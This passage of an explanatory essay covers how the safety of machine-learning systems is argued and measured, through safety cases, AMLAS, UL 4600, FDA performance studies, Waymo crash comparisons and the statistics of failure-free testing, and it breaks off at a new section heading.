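A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Its purpose is to persuade an assessor. People who favour this approach want the truck's maker to explain why this truck is safe in this warehouse, and an independent assessor to look for flaws in the explanation. They don't want a standard to prescribe the techniques that earn acceptance.

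Their main reason is that the technology changes too quickly for a fixed list of techniques. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning has no established safety practice and that designs vary widely, so developers must justify their methods as well as apply them. A fixed list would already be hard to apply to the truck, because a network that estimates distances needs different tests from one that recognises people. Engineers also turned to safety cases when ordinary software spread quickly into safety-related work, and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control now call for them. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also calls for an overall argument, but only at the end of its own procedure.

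### A small safety case for the truck

A worker leaning out from a shelf is above the scanner's plane, so the stop depends on the camera. Suppose the operator bans picking from shelves while trucks are running, so that each truck meets such a worker less than once a year. SIL 2 then allows at most 1 failure in 100 of these encounters. The maker allots half of that, 1 in 200, to the network and the rest to the brakes and other hardware.

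The top claim is that the truck stops for these workers within the limit, in this warehouse and at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| A truck meets a leaning worker less than once a year | Near-miss records | Staff may not report near misses |
| The network misses at most 1 in 200 on the test set | 8 misses in 2,000 staged trials | The developers may have picked the network by its score on these trials |
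| The test set represents the warehouse | Comparison with a week of camera footage | The footage covers only the day shift |
| The truck stops in time once the network detects someone | Brake trials with a full load | The floor was dry |

The argument is the reasoning that leads from these four claims to the top one, and an assessor can challenge this reasoning as well as the evidence. For example, none of the four claims covers a dirty lens, so they could all be true of a truck that still hits someone, and the maker needs to add a fifth.

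Safety engineers call a counter-argument a defeater. The maker has to refute each defeater or openly accept the doubt that remains. Suppose the assessor investigates the defeater about the day shift and finds that everyone in the 2,000 trials wore a high-visibility vest, while contractors in dark jackets make up a quarter of the people who lean out. The count of 8 misses is still correct, but it no longer supports the top claim because the third claim has failed. The maker can no longer justify calling the truck safe, though nobody has yet shown that it is dangerous.

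New trials with dark jackets then produce 12 misses in 200, or 6 percent. The overall miss rate is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 6 = 1.8 percent, more than three times the network's allowance. The maker could retrain the network and test it again, or ask the operator to require everyone to wear a vest. Requiring vests adds the claim that people obey the rule, which needs its own evidence. Neither remedy affects the brake trials, so the assessor knows which parts of the case to reopen.

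The first claim matters because, if a truck running round the clock met a leaning worker once a week, SIL 2 would limit failures per hour instead of per encounter. Missing 1 worker in 200 would then result in about 30 times the allowed rate.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

It is hard to know in advance which claims a learned component needs. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer a template developed at the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, each with an argument pattern that developers complete with their own evidence. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, the process yields 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

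Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car's stop-sign detector.

1. Scoping. Developers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role, and derive safety requirements that would apply to any technology. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
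2. Requirements. They translate these into quantities that they can measure on a model, and check the translation by expert review or simulation. Here the detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines misses, false detections and how well the outlines fit. It must keep that score through stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to signs.
3. Data. They set requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and record how they met them. The example's images come from Germany although the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to find and remove the irrelevant signs. Heavy rain is too rare in the images, so the developers add synthetic ones.
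4. Learning. A development log records each choice of model and training method, with the reasons. Several candidate networks pass the internal tests, and the log explains which balance of misses and false detections the developers preferred.
5. Verification. People independent of the developers test the model on separate data that over-represent difficult cases. In the example they increase artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90, then compare that level with the fog the car is likely to meet.
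6. Deployment. Developers list their assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and repeat the tests on the car's own computer, where a smaller software library stores the parameters less precisely.

In the second stage of the example, meeting the translated requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the original one. A detector that outlines 92 percent of stop signs well and never reports a false one has an average precision of about 0.92. It passes the translated requirement of 0.90 but fails the original, which demands 95 percent. Paterson and colleagues note that developers have to show that the score satisfies all three safety requirements, but sketch how to do so only for the position of the sign. In a file of test reports, the detector's score would look like a pass, whereas AMLAS makes the translation a separate claim with its own evidence, so an assessor knows where to look for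 the gap.

The method covers only the learned component. Developers who use it assume that the requirements from the system's hazard analysis are right, so the claim about how often workers lean out would belong to a wider safety case for the whole truck. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how developers can define precise metrics for safety requirements or justify data quality requirements on safety grounds.

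### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which adds examples for trucking. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering, "We're standardizing the safety case" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*).

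The standard requires some specific documents, such as a hazard log, but no particular design process. Under each clause it lists prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended, for things a maker might forget, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre marks on fresh black asphalt. UL 4600 thus returns to a long list, but of topics rather than techniques, and makers can skip topics that don't apply. The scope clause in ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to extend the lists.

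*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) says that the draft that went to a vote required makers to report at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects for perception. The maker still has to argue which rates are good enough. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that whoever creates the safety case is also responsible for defining what "safe" means in it. The truck's maker could choose a lenient definition and then argue flawlessly that the truck meets it, so an assessor should examine the definition first.

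Conformity requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, explains that experts in the development team judge the technical substance, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor could be an employee of the maker, although Koopman encouraged companies to use an outside body. The standard's second edition revised the rules on external and independent assessment in 2022. An assessor checking for completeness would catch the missing claim about the dirty lens but might well accept the footage from the day shift.

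UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. An indicator is a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Koopman gives the example of a camera that misses 1 percent of objects. That figure alone is not an indicator, because whether 1 percent is good enough depends on the other sensors and where the vehicle drives.

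Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as unexpected emergency stops, are meant to give warning before harm happens. The standard requires makers not to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the two, so that a maker will recalibrate its leading indicators if, for example, they predicted two collisions and ten happened.

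### A published case for a self-driving car

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, present parts of a safety case for a system from the British company Wayve that uses a single neural network for all driving tasks. One author works for Wayve. They use Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, who also favour conventional guards around learned components. The method limits an argument to five kinds of step and requires a "side claim" to justify any step whose reasoning is open to doubt. It also asks developers to look actively for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

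The case starts with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replaces it with a more concrete one, that the vehicle meets all its requirements. The side claim is that those requirements are complete and correct. Chen and colleagues then divide the work into 15 steps, from gathering requirements to maintaining cars on the road. For each step, they ask about the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and how each was checked. They collect the resulting sub-arguments, at least 150 in all, in 15 worksheets.

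The paper presents three of these, covering the requirements documents, the staff who test the system, and the procedures after release. The evidence for the first high-level requirements is the documents themselves, backed by a review report. For the testing staff, the evidence is their CVs, backed by reports on whether each person is suitably qualified and experienced. The case shows clearly who was responsible for what, and an assessor could use it to find a step that nobody had staffed or checked.

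It contains almost no argument about how the car drives. Its claims about the test manager's qualifications, for example, don't show how often the car fails to yield to a pedestrian. The side claim that the requirements are complete, on which everything else depends, is supported by reviews and audits. The worksheet template has columns for claims, evidence and checks on the evidence but none for defeaters, the counter-arguments that are the main innovation of Assurance 2.0.

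### Writing to persuade

The main objection to this approach is that the maker writes the safety case to get its own product accepted. The maker looks for evidence that the truck is safe, finds some, and stops looking. The assessor then reads what the maker chose to include. The result can be misleading even if everyone is honest, because a team that believes in its detector may never think to check how it performs on the night shift.

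This objection gets some support from the review of the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. According to the safety consultancy Risktec (2018), the review called for a new approach to safety cases, which would be more focused and written in-house. It also proposed renaming them "risk cases" to remind people that they are about managing risk and that nobody should assume safety. One accident to a conventional aircraft can't show how often safety cases mislead, but it does show that having one doesn't stop people from assuming that a system is already safe.

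The problem is worse when the safety case comes late. Chen and colleagues observe that engineers sometimes draw up its diagrams to document decisions they have already made. Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, argued in *Safety Cases* (2014), a mailing-list discussion, that quantitative analysis directly improves safety only if it leads to changes in design or operation, and is otherwise "evidence without improvement". Tracy White objected that nobody can claim to have got a design right without evidence. Both can be correct. Following Rae, the truck's assessor could usefully ask what the maker changed because of the safety case. If the maker changed nothing, either the first design was excellent or nobody examined it closely.

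Defenders answer that a good case should record the arguments against itself. If the maker has to write "the footage covers only the day shift" next to the claim it threatens, the assessor can see the doubt and ask whether it was resolved. This does little about doubts the maker hasn't thought of, and a team under pressure can fill the record with objections that are easy to refute. Chen and colleagues themselves list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters (doubts about the argument) among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

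Independent challenge goes further if the challengers can run their own tests. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a robot arm for grasping space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for an existing system, deliberately introduced faults and tested the arm both in simulation and on a physical rig. The rig exposed hardware limitations that affected requirements which had appeared satisfied in simulation. An assessor who had read only the simulation results would have had no reason to doubt them.

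Indicators can reveal a false assumption even when no one is inclined to doubt it. If the case for the truck assumes that everyone wears a vest, the operator can have someone count the people without one in a sample of footage from the ceiling cameras and compare their share with a threshold of, say, 1 in 1,000. The count shouldn't come from the truck's own detector, because it would leave out the people the detector misses.

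Ratiu and colleagues caution that a claim can be false while all its indicators stay within their thresholds, and that a warning may come too late to prevent an accident. They therefore suggest a second layer of indicators to monitor the first, for instance by recording every loss that occurred without earlier warning. Field experience can also reveal a hazard that the hazard analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues report that use of a prostate cancer system with an AMLAS safety case led its assessors to reopen the hazard analysis, because the system could classify a sample correctly and still mark too little of the diseased tissue.

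These replies limit wishful thinking most when a claim includes a number that someone other than its author can check. For the truck, the obvious candidate is the network's miss rate, which the maker can measure before any truck drives among workers.

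## The view that measured performance should decide

Some people think the measured rate of harm should decide whether a system is accepted. They argue that if driverless trucks injure fewer workers than forklift drivers do, the trucks should be accepted even if nobody can explain how the network recognises a person. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because patients got better. On this view, the main test is positive risk balance, which compares the system with people doing the same task.

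Its supporters stress that refusing a system also harms people. Suppose forklift drivers injure 10 workers per million hours and the trucks would injure 4. Waiting for a better explanation would then mean six more injuries for every million hours worked. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

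Medical regulators mostly measure performance before release, on cases where the right answer is known. For driverless cars, the best-known evidence comes from counting crashes once they are on the road.

### What the FDA expects of a performance study

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices may go on sale. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft from January 2025, sets out what it expects of learned software. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finalising the draft is one of the agency's top priorities for the coming year. A separate FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers pre-approved updates.

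The draft counts both performance and how developers built and trained the model as evidence. But it acknowledges that a complete explanation of a deep neural network may not be feasible, so acceptance still depends heavily on the performance study.

For example, developers of software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays write down the study plan and the criterion for success before they run the test, and may not adjust the model in response to the results. They keep the test data away from the development team and generally collect them at different hospitals from the training data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

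Developers also need a reference standard, the best available truth about each patient, which serves as the test oracle. If radiologists provide it, the developers report how many took part, their qualifications, how often they disagreed and how the disagreements were settled. The radiologists must not see the software's output, since it could influence their answers.

The main result might be sensitivity, the share of patients with a collapsed lung whom the software detects. Suppose it detects 184 of 200, or 92 percent, and the developers had set a goal of 90 percent. Another 200 patients would probably give a slightly different figure, so the FDA generally does not accept the estimate alone as the primary analysis. Evaluations typically use a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of studies. For a sensitivity *s* measured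 on *n* patients, a common approximation is

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*).

The 95 percent confidence interval for the software's sensitivity is 0.92 ± 0.038, or about 88 to 96 percent. The study misses its goal because the lower limit is below 90 percent. If the software had detected the condition in 920 of 1,000 patients who had it, the estimate would still be 92 percent, but the interval would run from 90.3 to 93.7 percent and the study would succeed. The developers also have to report how often the software correctly clears healthy patients, because software that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100 percent.

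Developers can make the interval look narrower by counting images instead of patients. Five X-rays from each of 200 patients make 1,000 images, but a patient whose lung is hard to read may be missed in all five. The draft therefore calls for methods that account for repeated measurements.

The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images before analysing them. Suppose the study began with 250 patients and the software refused the images of 50, leaving the 200 counted above. Some of the refused images may have been difficult rather than poor. The FDA recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every refusal as a failure, which here lowers the sensitivity to 184 out of 250, or 74 percent. The truck's maker could inflate its detector's measured performance in the same way by leaving images with glare out of the test.

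For software that assists a doctor, the main study usually compares doctors working with and without it. This comparison gets harder when the software writes free text instead of giving a yes or no. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach as competency-based.

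### When another hospital checks the figures

Much of the case for testing at other sites comes from experience with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals and had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

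Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent. It raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays, but only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

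Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The study covers one hospital system, so it can't show how well the model performed elsewhere. But hospitals were already using the model when the results were published, and the developer's score had not accurately predicted its performance in the system studied.

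### Counting crashes in a driverless fleet

Waymo's newest comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the car.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
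|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The benchmark comes from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for "any reported injury" because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo does not list deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result.

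Waymo chose these methods itself, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Operators have had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, which makes Waymo's 68 percent lower, with an interval from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

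Critics think human drivers are the wrong standard, and the transport news site Streetsblog (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline about the study. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody records how many miles they drive. The nearest available test narrows the benchmark by the age of the car instead of driver behaviour. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

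Location matters more. In the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 3 percent higher in Austin, where there were few miles. The human benchmarks for San Francisco also differ widely, with 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's analysis. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it to only about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of area, because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars work, while the IIHS study covers the wider urban area. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 64 percent lower than a benchmark of 1.9, instead of 90 percent lower than Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's weighting is defensible because busy streets do have more crashes, but a reader who sees only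 the percentage can't tell how much of it depends on the choice of area.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared several driverless operators' crashes with those of human drivers and found that occupancy accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in the share of crashes that caused injury. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag figures show a reduction similar to the one in injuries.

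None of these points seems large enough to erase the advantage. Even if Waymo's overall benchmark for injury crashes were double the correct figure, its rate would still be 64 percent below the corrected benchmark. But the result applies only to one company on the roads it has driven. Other operators don't publish enough mileage for the same calculation, and Waymo's record doesn't show that their cars are safe.

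### What an average can hide

In the forklift example, drivers injure 10 workers per million hours and the driverless trucks injure 4. If 2 of the 10 are crouching and all 4 of the 4 are, the trucks make the warehouse safer on average but double the risk for people who pick from the lowest shelves. If the maker's own tests had shown that the network misses crouching workers, those injuries were also predictable, and a cheap extra sensor might have prevented them. The lower total number of injuries doesn't make it reasonable to have left the sensor out.

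Driverless cars have already had failures of this kind, which a good average safety record would not excuse. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. One such event barely changes a fleet's crash rate, but Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and one in 2018, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, were enough to shut down driverless programmes. They also write that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

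Evidence from use also has the drawback that people must be exposed to the system before anyone can count the injuries. The IIHS study found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes. The interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so cyclists might have faced anywhere from about a third of the usual risk to nearly four times as much. Waymo's later figures, on over five times the mileage, show 9 cyclist injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 65. These figures are reassuring, but cyclists were already sharing the road with the cars when there was too little data to show whether they faced more or less risk than usual.

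### Limits on groups, exposure and single failures

Supporters of measurement can set a limit for each group as well as for the average. The truck would then have to be at least as safe as a forklift for crouching workers, and the trucks in the example would fail. Waymo's figures meet limits like these for the groups it reports, with 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent fewer involving cyclists and 82 percent fewer involving motorcyclists.

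The FDA asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, among other factors. Small groups give imprecise estimates. If 20 of the 200 patients with collapsed lungs are over 85 and the software detects 18 of them, a method suited to small samples gives a confidence interval of about 70 to 97 percent for the detection rate. The draft requires enough patients for a statistically significant result only when the developer makes a specific claim about the group.

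Staged release reduces the number of people exposed while evidence is limited. Waymo drove about 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. The 2020 driving could reveal little besides gross faults. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 74,000 miles would produce about 0.1 injury crashes, so even a car ten times as dangerous would probably have had only about one.

Staged deployment also requires someone to monitor the crash data as the fleet grows. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. IIHS researchers had to read hundreds of reports by hand. Jang used a language model for this task, but its crash classifications matched the structured records only 74 percent of the time.

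The last safeguard is to forbid certain failures, however good the average performance is. The truck's maker could rule that a truck must never hit a person in plain view at 2.5 metres, and refuse to release a version that does so in testing, even if its overall injury rate would be excellent. Deciding beforehand which failures are unreasonable requires a hazard analysis and an argument. Waymo itself uses a safety case to decide before release whether a version of its software is safe enough, and uses the crash figures afterwards to check that the decision was sound.

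## Whether testing can show that failures are rare enough

Crash records become available only after a system is in use. Before release, the truck's maker can run the truck many times and, if it never fails, infer that failures are rare. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how rare failures have to be.

### The failure-free test rule

Suppose each run is an independent trial and the truck fails in a share *p* of them. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The maker wants this chance to be at most 5 percent, so that a truck with a failure rate of *p* or worse would rarely pass:

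(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100, the maker needs about 300 trials without a failure.

Engineers call this 95 percent confidence, which means that a system over the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that it does not mean a 95 percent probability that the system is safe enough.

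The same rule works for hours of operation, provided that people step into the truck's path as often as they do in normal use.

| Highest permitted rate of dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | One truck, running continuously | A thousand trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1: 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| SIL 2: 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3: 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
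| SIL 4: 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

One failure during the test raises the required amount of testing from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, and two raise it to 6.3/*p*. A truck that meets the limit can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is a third of the SIL 2 limit, it will fail once every 3 million hours on average, and it has a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure.

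The rule is much more practical for hazards that rarely arise. Each truck meets a worker leaning out from a shelf less than once a year, so the network is allowed to miss 1 such person in 200. About 600 staged trials without a miss would show that it meets this limit. The safety case described earlier had 8 misses in 2,000 trials. That is 0.4 percent, below the limit of 0.5 percent, but it doesn't yet show that the true miss rate is within the limit, because a network that misses 0.72 percent of people would still have a 1 in 20 chance of 8 or fewer misses. With 8 misses, the maker would need about 2,900 trials to show this.

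Measuring performance before release can therefore settle some questions, but not whether a truck that encounters people all day fails less than once in a million hours.

### Where the argument comes from

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software would run about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

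Removing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had repaired a program step by step. The programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on measuring it, and liked neither.

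Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about 1 chance in 1,000 of surviving the next million.

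They applied similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next truck does not meet its target. This is a problem for the view that a system should be accepted because its development process was controlled, since nobody yet has even ten learned detectors with proven failure rates of this order.

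The best-known version of the argument is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

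Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost the 275 million required, and have very probably passed that figure since. But those 275 million miles must be free of deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Waymo reports a combined rate for serious injuries and deaths, which corresponds to roughly three crashes, and does not list the deaths separately. Its mileage is also only about 3 percent of the 8.8 billion. Measured performance now provides a lot of evidence about injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, but still little about deaths.

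In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) called the 400-year calculation "just silly" because it assumes only a hundred cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a manufacturer can't put 100,000 cars on public roads to find out whether they are safe enough to be there. In the same exchange, Strigini defended the original calculation as a best case because it assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. That assumption is normally wrong, so a claim that fails even under it is clearly too optimistic.

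### Why 10,000 test images may count as 200

A computer can test a detector on millions of stored images overnight, but the rule needs *independent* trials, and frames from one scene are no more independent than several X-rays of one patient.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If *N* images come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have a correlation of *r*, they are worth about

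*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent images. Suppose the truck's test set has 10,000 frames from 100 scenes, with 100 frames each, and the correlation is 0.5. The effective number is 10,000/50.5, or about 200. If the detector misses nobody, a tester who counts frames will claim a miss rate below 3 in 10,000. The data support a limit of only about 1.5 percent, which is 50 times higher. (The correction was designed for averages, so with no misses at all it is a rough guide.)

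Filming each scene for longer hardly helps. With 1,000 frames per scene, the set would contain 100,000 frames but still be equivalent to about 200 independent ones. With 200 scenes of 50 frames, the total would stay at 10,000 frames but be equivalent to nearly 400 independent ones. The truck's maker should therefore spend its money on filming new people, places and lighting.

Hours of driving are not fully independent either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs change gradually, so a system that enters conditions it can't handle tends to stay in them. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely, or the surroundings can get steadily harder to handle. For the truck, low winter sun might cause twenty misses in one afternoon and none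 for the rest of the month.

This weakens any performance figure reported without an explanation of how the testers chose their samples. It also supports the safety-case view, because a safety case can state independence as a separate claim that an assessor can challenge.

### Starting from what the maker already knows

The 3/*p* rule does not use anything the maker knew before testing. In Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses that earlier evidence as a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and nobody has evidence for that much detail.

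Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90 percent confident that the truck fails less than once in 10 million hours". It then considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one least favourable to the truck. With no failures in *n* hours, the worst case assumes that a good truck only just meets its target rate *ε*, and that a bad one only just exceeds the permitted rate *b*. Zhao and colleagues' result for the final confidence then becomes

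*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

where *θ* is the confidence before testing. For the truck, *b* is 10⁻⁶ per hour and *ε* could be 10⁻⁷. The table shows how much failure-free running would raise the assessor's confidence to 95 percent.

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
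| 90% | 0.83 million |
| 94% | 0.21 million |

An assessor who starts at 90 percent needs little more than a quarter of the 3 million hours, but one who starts at 50 percent gets no reduction. The method therefore relies heavily on the earlier evidence. For conventional software, that evidence might be a long record of similar products. For the truck's network, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) reaches 90 percent after eight successes out of eight, but showing that each earlier product met the 10⁻⁷ target would have taken 30 million hours.

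Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of starting confidence, a simple conventional guard that can stop the vehicle. The guard's verification results justify some confidence before any road test. This supports the view that safety should depend on conventional protection. It also leaves a smaller but useful role for the process view, because careful development can justify part of the starting confidence even if it can't justify acceptance alone.

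Assuming the worst case, instead of a convenient shape for the prior that no evidence supports, can increase the required testing about tenfold. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands a program must handle before an assessor can be 99 percent sure that it will handle the next 46. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, the answer was 4,602 demands without a failure. When they kept only what that prior implies about three broad ranges of failure probability and assumed the worst within each, the number rose to 46,861. If the program failed once, the totals were 9,229 and 52,320.

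Missing detail in the records can have an even larger effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a hypothetical monitor that intervenes when a driverless car is about to do something unsafe. An assessor starts with 90 percent confidence in the monitor's accuracy and needs 95 percent. The monitor fails once after about 900 billion classifications without a failure. If the assessor knows whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, regaining the lost confidence takes about 10 trillion further classifications in the worst case. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor calculates a far too optimistic number, about a thousand times smaller.

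In one version of the calculation, no amount of further testing is enough. In that version, the assessor has evidence about the total failure rate but none about each type of failure, so the clean record could mean either that one type is practically impossible or that the monitor has been lucky. A single failure of that type rules out the first explanation and leaves the second.

The 2026 study also found that if the assessor had any doubt about independence, more failure-free running at first raised the worst-case confidence but eventually lowered it towards zero. This is because a very long run without failures can mean that conditions stayed easy. For example, a truck that has worked for months in a dim warehouse may never have been exposed to the glare that makes its detector fail.

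### Weighted simulation, separate parts and a second layer

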